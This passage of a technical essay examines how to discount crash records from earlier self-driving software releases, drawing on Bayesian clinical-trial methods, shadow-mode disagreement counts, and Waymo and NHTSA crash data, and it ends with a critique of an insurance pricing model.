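*Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that, in simulations, the Time Machine's estimates had a smaller mean squared error than those from concurrent controls alone or from pooling all controls. The method borrows from the whole trial when results are stable and mostly from adjacent intervals when they drift. *Statistical modeling to adjust for time trends in adaptive platform trials* (2024) reports that, in simulations with a linear trend, the Time Machine kept the false positive rate approximately at its target and had more power than a standard regression with a separate term for each interval. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* adds that the method's estimates are nearly unbiased only if the time trend is the same in all treatment groups and the analyst chooses suitable intervals and priors.

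That condition matters because the method estimates the trend from patients in every treatment group, then corrects the older controls for it, as Bofill Roig, König and colleagues (2022) explain in *Two approaches to analyze platform trials incorporating non-concurrent controls*. A drug that stays in the trial for two years shows how much outcomes shifted while the treatment stayed the same. A fleet has no equivalent if each release replaces the last. Even if the operator kept some cars on A, those cars would show changes in traffic or weather, not how B's software differs from A's. Only the smoothing between neighbouring intervals applies to releases, and the favourable simulations tested it together with the correction.

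The breast cancer trial I-SPY 2 shows that old data can suddenly lose relevance. *Ganitumab and metformin plus standard neoadjuvant therapy in stage 2/3 breast cancer* reports that the trial at first compared each drug only with concurrent controls. In September 2013, the FDA approved a new combination containing pertuzumab for patients with HER2-positive tumours. The investigators and the safety board then required the trial to drop its control treatment for those patients because it lacked pertuzumab. Later analyses used all controls since the trial opened, with an adjustment for time trends. A discount based only on elapsed months would hardly have changed between August 2013 and early 2014, when the control treatment went out of use.

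*Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials* found that none of the completed trials it reviewed had adjusted for time, although several discussed the problem.

### What regulators advise

FDA's (2020) guidance on complex innovative trial designs says that a prior can include "downweighting of earlier data relative to contemporaneous data". The guidance permits a discount for age but doesn't require one or suggest a rate. FDA asks anyone who discounts historical data directly to justify the decision and the size of the discount. A company that proposed $\delta = 0.8$ because it is a common value would not meet that standard.

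FDA's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) lists recency as one factor in the relevance of data, alongside similarity of patients, treatment and measurement, and any important changes over time. It distinguishes static discounting, which borrows the same amount regardless of the new data, from dynamic discounting, which borrows less when the old and new data differ. The geometric rule and the drift rule are both static. FDA considers static methods easier to design but notes that dynamic ones often give less bias and smaller errors.

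FDA is stricter about non-concurrent controls. In *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026), also a draft, it prefers concurrent controls for the main comparison and accepts others only in rare circumstances, such as some rare diseases. The company should agree with FDA on the use of non-concurrent controls before the trial starts, so that it can't bring in older patients after seeing that the current controls did badly. FDA wants to know the expected gap in calendar time and how likely it is that something changed during that time. It warns that bias can remain even after adjusting for trends.

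### The case for a fixed schedule

A discount based on release count is easy to explain. It needs no data about the new release, so it works for deaths, where the crash record provides almost no evidence for choosing a weight. An operator can publish the schedule years ahead, and nobody can change it after a bad month. The operator also can't choose to drop an old release as out of date, because every release stays in the calculation and loses weight at a known rate.

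The exact schedule may not matter much for prediction. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the weight that gives the best average predictions for new data when the true difference between old and new is known. For crash counts and a small difference $\Delta$ in log crash rate, the formula reduces to

$$a_0 = \frac{1}{1 + x_0\,\Delta^2}$$

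For A's 80 crashes, the best weight is about 0.6 if B's true rate is 10% higher and about 0.02 if it is double. Using twice the best weight gives the new data only about 14% less probability than the best forecast would (a difference of 0.15 on the log scale). Reznik concludes that a rough estimate of the difference in rates is enough. That is reassuring for forecasting but less so for a safety limit, because changing the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 in the earlier example turned B's failure into a pass.

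The formula has the same form as the drift rule, with $\Delta^2$ in place of $k\sigma^2$. The number of releases is useful only as a proxy for the squared difference in crash rates, and it is a good proxy if every release changes the software by a similar amount.

### What should the clock count?

Releases vary greatly in how much they change. One may correct a lane marking on a map, and another may replace the planner, the component that decides where the car goes. Suppose a map fix has a spread of 0.02 and a retrained planner a spread of 0.3. Adding up the variances for A's 80 crashes, the drift rule gives these weights:

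| Updates since A | Weight counting releases ($\delta = 0.8$) | Weight using each update's own spread |
|---|---|---|
| Ten map fixes | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| One retrained planner | 0.80 | 0.12 |

A discount that grows with the number of releases discards most of A's record after ten trivial changes but keeps most of it after one major change. The two spreads are invented, but for any plausible pair, this rule would still wrongly discount the record more after the trivial changes than after the major one.

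Release counts are also easy to manipulate, even though the schedule itself is fixed. A developer that labelled ten updates as minor revisions of one release would raise A's weight from 0.11 to 0.80 without changing the software. A regulator could prevent this by counting every change to the software in the cars, but the developer could still bundle updates. If each release combined two updates and drove 20 million miles, the memory limit would double to 100 million miles. Bundling would affect the drift rule less, because with $\sigma$ still at 0.1 the total would rise only from 33 crashes to 49.

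Bundling changes into fewer releases would make each release larger and harder to check. Discounting strictly by the number of releases could also discourage safety fixes, because a company with 50 million miles of credit would lose 10 million by releasing one small correction.

Calendar time is much harder to manipulate, and medical trials often use it. The Time Machine uses calendar intervals, and the REMAP-CAP platform trial planned to adjust for 13-week blocks. The main alternative, described in *NCC*, is to start a new period whenever a drug joins or leaves the trial. *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials* also tries equal calendar intervals in ordinary regression models, and warns that changes over time, such as new variants of a disease, may affect treatments differently.

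Discounting by calendar time makes sense when conditions change while the treatment stays fixed. It makes much less sense for a fleet whose cities and reporting rules stay fixed. If a release ran unchanged for a year, its early miles would be discounted, while a new planner introduced after a week would barely affect the weight. Reznik also shows that if the old and new rates are both constant, lowering the old data's weight as new data arrive gives essentially no improvement. B's miles already dilute A's, so an extra weekly discount would count the same effect twice.

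The size of the code change is also a poor measure, although it seems closer to what matters. Changing one number in the braking code can affect more crashes than tidying up ten thousand lines, and retraining a neural network can alter the car's behaviour everywhere without changing any code.

| Clock | Where it misleads | How a developer could keep more credit |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | The same release runs for a year, or a major one arrives after a week | Make larger changes in less time |
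| Release count | A map fix counts as much as a new planner | Renumber or bundle updates |
| Size of code change | Small edits can have large effects, and retraining may not show up at all | Move changes into maps or network weights |

A better version of the drift rule would give each release its own spread, agreed on by the developer and an independent assessor before the release goes on the road. They could set a small value for map corrections and a large one for anything that retrains the planner. This would still fix the discount in advance, and it would remove most of what a developer could gain by renumbering releases, because splitting or merging updates leaves the total variance about the same. But justifying 0.02 for one kind of update and 0.3 for another would still require crash records from many releases of each kind or direct measurements of how the car's driving changed.

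## Can measured differences in driving behaviour set the discount?

To give each release its own between-release spread, a safety team needs to measure how much the new software changes the car's driving. Developers already take such measurements before deploying a release. The driverless taxi company Waymo uses data from earlier versions in its release decisions if those versions "remain behaviorally relevant", according to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). This is an informal discount based on behaviour, but the paper gives no test for relevance and no weight for the older miles.

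### How developers compare two releases

In shadow mode, release A drives the car while B receives the same sensor data and computes what it would have done. In a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla describes features that run in the background on customers' cars "without actuating vehicle controls". Tesla compares the features' output with its existing driver-assistance system and with what the human drivers did.

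Shadow mode can reveal faults that isolated tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment on software upgrades for embodied agents, which are AI systems that act through a physical or simulated body. Of the faults detected, isolated tests caught 60% and shadow mode caught the other 40%. One kind of fault, unstable retrying after a failed action, appeared only under live timing. The split may be different for cars, but their software also has to work in real time.

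Developers can also run B on recorded drives. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes two kinds of "simulated deployment". In the first, engineers re-simulate a software version on historical logs, which covers a huge distance quickly. In the second, the new version drives on public roads with a trained operator, and engineers simulate only what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. The second method is slower but more credible, because the software is driving a real car almost all the time. Waymo considers neither simulation nor road driving sufficient alone.

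These comparisons are fast enough for frequent releases. Waymo (2022) describes running new versions through thousands of simulated scenarios within hours. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) sets a limit of several weeks for a full round of tests in which another road user does something dangerous.

Waymo also estimates a new release's crash rate before deployment. Favarò and colleagues explain that the company combines real collisions with simulated collisions and near-collisions, drawn from testing and past operations. It compares the result with a human benchmark and checks whether the new release does worse than earlier ones.

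### From disagreements to crash rates

Suppose B runs in shadow mode on A's cars, and engineers record a disagreement each time B would have acted differently, for example by braking half a second later. The simple accounting below, which links disagreements to crash rates, is not a published method.

Let $d$ be the number of disagreements per million miles. Let $q_A$ be the chance that a disagreement ends in a crash if A handles it, and $q_B$ the chance if B does. In the rest of the driving the releases act alike, so they have the same crash rate there, $c$ per million miles. The total rates are

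$$\lambda_A = c + d\,q_A, \qquad \lambda_B = c + d\,q_B$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\lambda_B - \lambda_A = d\,(q_B - q_A)$$

Suppose the releases disagree 1,000 times per million miles, and a regulator will accept a rise of at most 0.1 injury crashes per million miles, an eighth of A's rate. Then $q_B - q_A$ can be at most $0.1/1{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000.

Since $q_A$ can't be negative, it is enough to show that $q_B$ is below 1 in 10,000. The reasoning behind Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles applies here. If $n$ simulated disagreements produce no crash, we can be 95% confident that the chance of a crash is below about $3.0/n$. The operator therefore needs about 30,000 simulated disagreements if none ends in a crash, or about 47,000 if one does.

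At 1,000 disagreements per million miles, 30 million of A's 100 million miles of logs would supply 30,000 cases. Ruling out the same rise by counting B's crashes on the road would take over 200 million miles, even if B were exactly as safe as A and we knew A's rate perfectly. Using the logs takes fewer miles because $c$ cancels out. A crash count includes all the crashes that both releases would have had, and random variation in those crashes obscures the difference between the releases.

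A rise in deaths is much harder to rule out. A rise of 0.001 deaths per million miles would be about a tenth of the human death rate. Ruling it out would take 3 million simulated disagreements without a death, from 3 billion miles of logs.

A raw disagreement rate means little without a measure of severity, as two invented changes show:

| Change in B | Disagreements per million miles | Added chance of a crash in each | Rise in crashes per million miles |
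|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps slightly further left in its lane | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| Reacts later to cars pulling out | 10 | 1 in 50 | 0.2 |

The change in lane position causes 100 times as many disagreements, but the later reaction adds 200 times as many crashes. Engineers can also alter $d$ just by redefining a disagreement. If they count differences of 10 centimetres instead of 50, $d$ rises and the average chance of a crash falls, but their product hardly changes.

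The average can also hide cases that B makes worse. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ContinualDrive* by updating learned planners with recorded drives and comparing them with the original versions in simulation. One original planner passed 32 of 56 scenarios. After one kind of update, it failed 9 that it had passed and passed 5 that it had failed, a net loss of 4. After another, it lost 19 and gained 4. For a fleet, an engineer can similarly count the disagreements in which only B crashes separately from those in which only A does. The difference between the two counts determines the change in crash rate, but the engineer would still want to examine every new crash.

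The calculation also requires a very accurate simulator. If the simulator wrongly produced a crash in one disagreement per thousand, 30,000 cases would contain about 30 false crashes. If it missed half of the real crashes, the operator would need 60,000 crash-free cases instead of 30,000. The cases must also be a fair sample of B's disagreements, because thousands of nearly identical cases from one junction provide little evidence about the rest of the city.

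### What clinical methods measure instead

The closest clinical method that sets the discount without using outcomes is the propensity-score-integrated power prior. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a patient with certain characteristics belongs to the new study rather than the old one. As Chen and colleagues describe, the analyst groups patients with similar scores and gives each group its own discount weight based on how much the old and new patients' scores overlap. The calculation uses the new patients' characteristics but not their results, so the analyst can finish it before seeing whether the treatment worked.

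Copying this method directly would not help a fleet operator much. The driving equivalent of patient characteristics would be road type, weather and time of day. If A and B drive in the same cities, these conditions overlap almost completely, and A's miles would get nearly full weight even if B had an entirely new planner. Adding driving behaviour to the characteristics can make the discount too heavy. If B always keeps 10 centimetres further left than A, the score separates every B drive from every A drive, so the overlap falls to zero and the analyst discards A's record over a harmless change.

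*A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* sets the discount weight from outcomes, using the probability that the old and new control groups differ by less than an agreed margin. The analyst can choose the margin to limit the increase in false positives. The method was built for yes-or-no outcomes, but it also works for crash rates. With a margin of 25%, A's weight would be about 0.45 after 8 crashes for B in 10 million miles and 0.04 after 16, a much clearer response than the normalised power prior gave. But the method borrows less when B has less data of its own. After a single crash in B's first 1.25 million miles, the weight would be below 0.2 even though B's rate matched A's exactly, because so few miles can't establish equivalence.

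Elastic priors also depend on outcomes. They widen the prior from the old data according to a predefined function of how much the old and new outcomes differ. An operator could keep the function and replace the difference in outcomes with a difference in driving behaviour, but someone would still have to justify the function.

Commensurate priors with discrepancy weights rely on expert judgement. Before a trial starts, experts give each old study a number from 0 (fully relevant) to 1 (irrelevant), and the method converts it into a spread. Whitehead, Wason and colleagues (2026) found in *Bayesian sample size determination using robust commensurate priors with interpretable discrepancy weights* that the original conversion was badly uneven. With the settings in their illustration, a discrepancy of 0.2, which an expert might choose to mean "mostly relevant", leaves a single old study with only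 about 4% of its information. With several old studies, a slightly higher discrepancy could even increase the amount borrowed.

Whitehead and colleagues combine the studies differently and rescale the weights so that a discrepancy of 0.5 discards half of the information. For crash counts, a discrepancy of $w$ on an even scale like this amounts to a discount weight of $1 - w$. Experts can understand the new scale more easily, but like any fixed weight, it implies a smaller spread $\sigma$ for a larger record. A discrepancy of 0.5 implies a $\sigma$ of 0.11 if A had 80 crashes but 0.035 if it had 800. A safety team that wants to express how much the software changed should therefore choose $\sigma$ directly.

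Neither these clinical papers nor Waymo's release criteria give a formula for converting disagreements between two driving releases into a discount. An operator would have to design one, and could do so in at least three ways.

### A weight calculated from disagreements

The simplest design makes $a_0$ a fixed function of the disagreement rate $d$, such as $a_0 = 1/(1 + d/1{,}000)$. An operator could compute this weight from one shadow-mode run or replay, without crash data, and publish it before B drives. But this function would give A's data a weight of 0.50 after the harmless change in lane position and 0.99 after the dangerous change in reaction time.

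A better function uses the largest rise in crash rate that is still plausible given the simulations. Reznik's formula, $a_0 = 1/(1 + x_0\Delta^2)$, converts a difference $\Delta$ in log crash rate into a weight. The table applies it to A's 80 crashes, again with 1,000 disagreements per million miles.

| Crash-free simulated disagreements | Largest plausible rise in crashes per million miles | Weight for A's record |
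|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.11 |
| 30,000 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.90 |

Under this rule, the weight on the old miles starts near zero and rises only as testing of the new release provides evidence that B's different behaviour is harmless. The rule ignores the possibility that B is safer than A, but in that case A's record leads to an overestimate of B's risk, which is a safer error than an underestimate.

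The weights can be no more reliable than the simulator, which supplies all the evidence that B's disagreements are safe. The rule also works poorly if B crashes in some disagreements, as any real release probably would. The operator would then have to compare those crashes with the ones B avoids and calculate an interval for the difference.

### A spread estimated from past releases

The operator could instead learn from experience how much a given amount of disagreement changes the crash rate. For each past pair of successive releases, engineers would replay the newer version on the older one's logs and calculate a severity-weighted disagreement score, $D$. They would then fit a model such as

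$$\log\lambda_{\text{new}} - \log\lambda_{\text{old}} \sim \text{Normal}(0,\ \gamma^2 D)$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant estimated from all the pairs. B's own score would then give its spread, $\sigma = \gamma\sqrt{D}$. This approach checks the measure of behaviour against real crashes, so it could reveal that the simulator's idea of severity has little to do with what happens on the road.

The difficulty is the amount of data required. If each release has 27 crashes, chance alone gives the difference between two log crash rates a standard deviation of about 0.27. With a true spread of 0.15, an analyst would need roughly 150 pairs of releases just to distinguish the spread from zero. At one release a month, that would take more than 12 years. With 270 crashes per release, about 14 pairs would be enough, but each release would have to drive about 340 million miles. Learning how the spread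 depends on $D$ would take even more data.

The operator would also need to keep old software working and retain its logs. Pooling several companies' records would help, but this design would need mileage for each release, and Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that US federal crash reports don't include mileage. They consider comparisons with earlier software versions possible in principle, but to their knowledge, only Waymo has published both crash and mileage data for its deployed fleet.

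### Full credit where the releases agree

The operator could also divide A's record instead of discounting all of it. A's crashes and miles would count in full where B would have acted as A did, and the operator would exclude the rest and gather new evidence about B for those situations. In the notation above, the operator can estimate $c$ from A's record and $d\,q_B$ from B's own driving or simulation.

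Suppose a replay shows that 60 of A's 80 crashes happened in situations where B would have acted the same way. Suppose also that B has driven 10 million miles with 8 crashes, 2 of them in situations where A would have acted differently. Engineers can identify these by running A in shadow mode on B's cars. Pooling the crashes where the releases agreed gives 66 in their combined 110 million miles, or 0.60 per million miles. B's other 2 crashes add 0.20 per million, so B's estimated crash rate is 0.80 per million miles, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The standard deviation would be 0.28 using B's miles alone.

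If B has had 16 crashes, the result depends on where they happened.

| B's 16 crashes | Estimated rate per million miles |
|---|---|
| 6 where the releases agree, 10 where they disagree | 1.60 |
| 14 where they agree, 2 where they disagree | 0.87 |

In the first case, the estimate reflects the full doubling of the crash rate, whereas a power prior with $a_0 = 0.5$ gave 0.94. In the second case, the borrowed miles hide most of the increase. But A's record predicts only 6 crashes for B where the releases agree, and 14 or more would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. A count that high would be strong evidence that the replay had missed an important difference, and the operator should then stop borrowing.

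This design is the most convincing of the three because it doesn't require choosing a curve or estimating a constant to turn disagreement into a weight. It needs logs from A detailed enough to reconstruct each crash, shadow-mode data in both directions, and some fresh evidence about B. A direct comparison of the two releases is also one of the few kinds of evidence that could support the stronger belief in Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues' analysis, that B is no worse than A whatever A's true failure rate.

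Chen and colleagues describe a clinical prior with a similar aim, the latent exchangeability prior. It models the old patients as a mixture of groups and borrows only from the group that shares the new patients' model. Analysts have to infer which old patients belong to that group, whereas a fleet operator can run both releases on the same sensor data and see where they differ.

### When the log stops being a fair test

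A log records how other road users responded to A. Once B does something different, the log no longer shows what would have happened next. If B brakes earlier than A did, the recorded car behind it will keep going as before and may hit B in the simulation, although a real driver would probably have slowed down.

One remedy is to replace the recording with simulated road users at that point. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) describes a system that tracks how far the tested software departs from the recorded path and makes this switch once the gap exceeds a threshold. The result then depends on how realistic the simulated road users are. In *ContinualDrive*, one update lowered a planner's score by 0.150 when other vehicles followed their recordings but by only 0.057 when they reacted. For another planner, one update raised the score by 0.005 with recorded vehicles and lowered it by 0.044 with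 reactive ones. Those last two changes are small enough to be chance, and an operator couldn't tell from them whether the update had helped.

The error is probably largest when B's driving differs most from A's, and these large differences are also the most likely to end in a crash. If B departs from A's path for half a second and then returns, the recording stays nearly valid. But if B enters a junction that A waited to enter, everything afterwards is a prediction.

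Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that such what-if simulations depend on their models and may not give a definitive answer. For example, a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Their calculations also show that failure data without enough detail can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use the data cautiously. Engineers should therefore record the direction of each disagreement, because a single count would combine braking when A didn't with failing to brake when A did, which are very different errors.

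### Do open-loop scores predict driving?

Shadow mode and simple replay are open-loop tests, because B's plans don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car as B directs and B must respond to the new situation, so small errors can accumulate. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop scores often penalise valid alternatives to what the recorded driver did.

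Li and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence because they compare each update with the version it would replace. One of their open-loop measures is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. For one of their two planners, the update reduced this error in 6 of 12 runs, but the closed-loop score fell in all 12. A release decision based on the distance alone would have approved half of those updates. The open-loop and closed-loop tests still ranked the 12 runs similarly, and both detected the other planner's worst failures. Open-loop scores may therefore identify which candidate is worse without showing whether either is safe to release.

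Some open-loop measures predict closed-loop driving much better than others. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores from open-loop and closed-loop benchmarks. Among seven driving models, distance from the human path had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with closed-loop performance, which could easily be due to chance. Among eight models, a composite score covering collisions, staying on the road and progress had a correlation of 0.90. The collision part alone had a correlation of only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress.

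Those figures don't mean that collisions matter less than progress, because all eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision measure, which left too little variation for a meaningful correlation. The closed-loop benchmark also penalises slow driving, so the model with the best collision score ranked only fifth. A discount for crash data needs a measure that predicts crashes, and a composite that predicts performance on this benchmark well may still predict injury crashes poorly.

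Results for vision-language models, which process both images and text, fall in between. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) found that tests of basic scene understanding had a rank correlation of 0.66 with closed-loop driving, while tests of higher-level reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.42.

Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) is more encouraging. It tested models of different scales and found that more training computation improved open-loop results and reduced closed-loop failures in a similar, regular way. It concludes that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. Successive releases from one company may resemble these models more than they resemble eight unrelated research models. But a developer may also create a release by retraining an existing planner on new data, as in *ContinualDrive*, where the proxy failed. Until a developer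 has shown that open-loop differences predict closed-loop ones across its own releases, it should use shadow mode to find disagreements and closed-loop simulation to judge them.

### Situations missing from the logs

A replay can only test B in situations that A encountered. If a situation arises once per 100 million miles, there is a 37% chance that A's 100 million miles don't contain it. If B had a fault that always caused a fatal crash in that situation, its injury crash rate would rise by only 0.01 per million miles, too little to affect the earlier calculations. But the fault would also add one death per 100 million miles, which is almost as high as the overall human death rate. Good agreement on A's logs can therefore justify borrowing A's data on injury crashes without justifying the same weight for its data on deaths.

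Simulating each logged disagreement many times, with small changes in speed or timing, would give a better estimate of $q_B$ for the situations in the logs, but would not reveal situations missing from them. Developers build scenarios to cover those. The tests that Kusano and colleagues describe draw on human crash data and expert knowledge as well as Waymo's own driving, and engineers stage some of the scenarios on a test track. The scenarios are not weighted by how often each occurs on the road, because the tests are meant to check the car's abilities, not to estimate a crash rate. An operator could use such a test to find a fault in B and refuse to borrow, but would have to estimate those frequencies before entering the results into the formula for $\lambda_B - \lambda_A$.

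### Who chooses the measure?

The developer usually owns the logs and the simulator and decides what counts as a disagreement. Favarò and colleagues describe a process in which Waymo's own committees set the targets for each test before an evaluation begins, but they publish no numerical targets. Setting targets in advance prevents the company from moving them after a bad result, but it can still choose a lenient measure. The six updates that looked better only in open loop show how much that choice could matter.

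A developer could also train B to imitate A on the stored logs. The disagreement rate would fall and A's record would count for more, even if B still behaved differently in new situations. To prevent this, an independent assessor could define what counts as a disagreement before the developer starts work on B, and keep a set of recent logs that the developer has never used for training. Comparing the disagreement rates on the assessor's logs and the developer's logs would show whether B matched A only on the logs used to train it.

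## What have these methods shown on real driving records?

An analyst needs the crashes and miles driven on each release to test any of these discounts on a real fleet. No company appears to publish miles by release, but US crash reports list a software version, and one insurance study has used those versions to estimate how much crash rates vary between them.

### What companies report

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required certain companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, these reports include the version of the driving software but no mileage. A company can request confidentiality for the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was within its intended operating conditions. Consumer Reports objects in *CR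 Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) that these redactions could hide critical details.

NHTSA received 517 reports of alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025 (*AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*, 2026). The agency is drafting a rule to write the reporting requirements into its regulations, and that rule would be a natural place to ask for mileage by release.

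Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage on its safety hub. The total was 170.7 million driverless miles at the end of 2025, 220.6 million in the update for March 2026, and 271.3 million through June 2026. Anyone can download the miles by location, but not by release. The files listed in Waymo (2025), the notes to an earlier update, don't break miles down by release either.

Waymo's crash rates combine all of these miles, which in effect gives every earlier release a discount weight of 1. Waymo says that dividing the miles into smaller groups would reduce statistical power, and that recent miles already outweigh older ones. The second point is correct, because the news site EVMagz gives a total of 96 million miles for June 2025, so about 65% of the current total comes from the year after that. Waymo also says that the hub is meant to measure the company's overall effect on safety compared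 with human drivers, and that the company approves new releases through a separate process.

Pooling would still be slow to reveal a bad release. Waymo drove 50.7 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or 19% of the total. If its crash rate had doubled for that whole quarter, the pooled rate would have risen by only 19%.

The fleet is now large enough that borrowing matters much less for injury crashes. A release that drove all of Waymo's miles for six weeks would cover about 23 million miles and, at the pooled rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, have about 16 injury crashes. With a between-release spread of 0.2, all the driving by one earlier release could add at most 25 crashes' worth of information. Borrowing matters more for serious injuries because they are much rarer. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers implies 3 crashes with a serious injury or death in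 271.3 million miles, so a release would average about 0.25 such crashes in six weeks.

### An early and a late block of Waymo miles

Waymo's figures allow one rough before-and-after comparison. The company's explanation of its statistics uses an earlier total of 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles. The current figures imply about 80 in 271.3 million miles, which leaves about 46 in the 200.2 million miles driven since the earlier total.

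| Block of miles | Airbag crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| First 71.1 million | 34 | 0.48 |
| Next 200.2 million | 46 | 0.23 |
| All 271.3 million | 80 | 0.29 |

The rate fell by about half (95% interval 25% to 69%). If the true difference is as large as the observed one, Reznik's formula gives the early miles a weight of 0.05. Full pooling overstates the later rate by 28%, and a commensurate prior with a spread of 0.2 would overstate it by 19%. Both errors are conservative because the early miles had a higher rate.

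Better software is a likely cause of the fall, but the comparison can't establish that. A change in the mix of cities is unlikely to explain it, because the current rates for individual cities range from 0.23 to 0.32, and if those rates had been constant, no mix of cities would give an expected rate of 0.48. But Waymo sometimes revises its methods between updates, so a change in which crashes it counts may account for part of the fall. Each block also covers many releases, so the comparison gives little information about how much the rate changes from one release to the next.

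### Jang's model of 648 Waymo crashes

Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, comes closest to measuring that. Jang builds a model for pricing insurance when a driverless fleet enters a new city or changes its software. The model borrows evidence from other cities and software versions.

The data are 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. They come from NHTSA's files, and all fall under the reporting rules that took effect in June 2025. Most are minor, because companies must also report many crashes without injuries. Jang estimates that Waymo drove about 116 million miles, by interpolating between the company's published totals. The crash rate is therefore 5.59 per million miles.

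The model for the log crash rate in city $c$ under version $v$ is

$$\log\lambda_{c,v} = \beta_0 + \mathbf{x}^{T}\boldsymbol\beta + \alpha_c + \gamma_v + \delta_{c,v}$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ describes roads, weather and time of day, $\alpha_c$ is a city effect, $\gamma_v$ a version effect and $\delta_{c,v}$ an adjustment for particular combinations of city and version. The version effects come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau_v$, the same structure that a MAP prior uses for releases.

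Jang estimates $\tau_v$ at 1.02, with a standard deviation of 0.26. Taken at face value, this would make miles from earlier versions almost useless. A single earlier version could contribute at most half a crash's worth of information about the next version, and any number of earlier versions together could contribute only about one crash's worth. Jang's prior gave $\tau_v$ only about a 4% chance of exceeding 1.02, so the estimate is not simply a product of a vague prior.

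The individual version effects are harder to believe. The last column below combines each one with the intercept, $\beta_0 = 0.02$, and sets the other effects to zero.

| Version label | Effect $\gamma_v$ | Standard deviation | Implied crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th generation, version 10 | 1.81 | 0.70 | 6.2 |
| 5th generation, version 9 | −0.82 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 6th generation, version 10 | −0.96 | 0.79 | 0.39 |

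According to these estimates, the most-used version crashes about 14 times as often as one of the other two versions and about 16 times as often as the other. If these estimates were right, Waymo's software would have had to become many times worse between versions 9 and 10 of the fifth generation, then improve again by a similar amount in the sixth.

More likely, the model uses the wrong mileage for each version. About 99% of the crashes are labeled with the most-used version, leaving six or seven for the other two. If all three versions were equally safe, the two rare ones would have driven about 1% of the miles, or 1.2 million. But for the fitted rates to add up to 648 crashes in 116 million miles, the rare versions would have to have driven about 13 million.

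Jang's appendices don't explain where such a figure could come from. The data appendix divides the miles among cities without mentioning versions, and the printed code takes the miles as given. Since Waymo doesn't publish miles by version, any division by version must rest on an assumption. If an analyst split each city's miles equally among all the combinations of version and quarter that had a crash, a version with a single crash in one quarter would get as many miles as the main version for that quarter, and would look extremely safe.

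Jang acknowledges that public data contain few distinct versions, but treats the version effect as well determined. Without real mileage, nobody can distinguish that effect from an error in dividing the miles, so the estimate of 1.02 should not be used as a between-release spread. The version labels are also too coarse for that purpose, because one covers nearly all crashes over more than ten months, when a fleet would normally receive several releases.

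### What the version effect does to Jang's other results

The version effects also distort the predictions for new cities. Jang predicts median rates of 0.68 crashes per million miles for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston, while the four existing cities average 5.59. The prediction formula in the appendix leaves out the version effect, so the predictions apply to a hypothetical version halfway between the common one and the rare ones. Adding the common version's effect of 1.81 multiplies the predictions by about six, to 4.2, 6.0 and 7.2, so an insurer that used the published medians would expect far too few crashes.

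The paper's evidence for borrowing between cities is better, though mileage is a problem there too. Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Models that allowed cities to differ predicted far better than a single pooled rate, with total log-likelihoods between −28 and −30, against −133 for the pooled rate (closer to zero is better). Most of the pooled model's poor score came from Phoenix.

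Jang divided the miles among cities by each city's share of all Waymo's driving up to December 2025. Phoenix has a large share of that total because Waymo has driven there for a long time, but driving in other cities has grown faster since. Subtracting the city figures that EVMagz reported for June 2025 from Waymo's figures for June 2026 better shows where the cars drove between those dates. The last column divides the same 116 million miles in those proportions.

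| City | Crashes | Rate with Jang's miles | Rate with miles divided by recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 2.90 | 4.2 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 6.98 | 6.9 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 7.23 | 5.3 |
| Austin | 74 | 10.15 | 6.0 |

The highest rate is now 1.7 times the lowest, down from 3.5 times. Cities still seem to differ, but much of the gap that made pooling look so bad came from the estimated miles. The total of 116 million miles is probably also too low, because Waymo's later figures imply that the four cities reached at least that distance between July 2025 and March 2026, and Jang's period is longer.

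In Jang's simulations, four cities are too few to show whether borrowing more from similar cities improves predictions, no matter how many crashes each city has. It would take about twelve cities to reliably detect the advantage over one simpler measure of similarity. Three releases were likewise too few to determine the spread between releases.

### Other work on changing driving software

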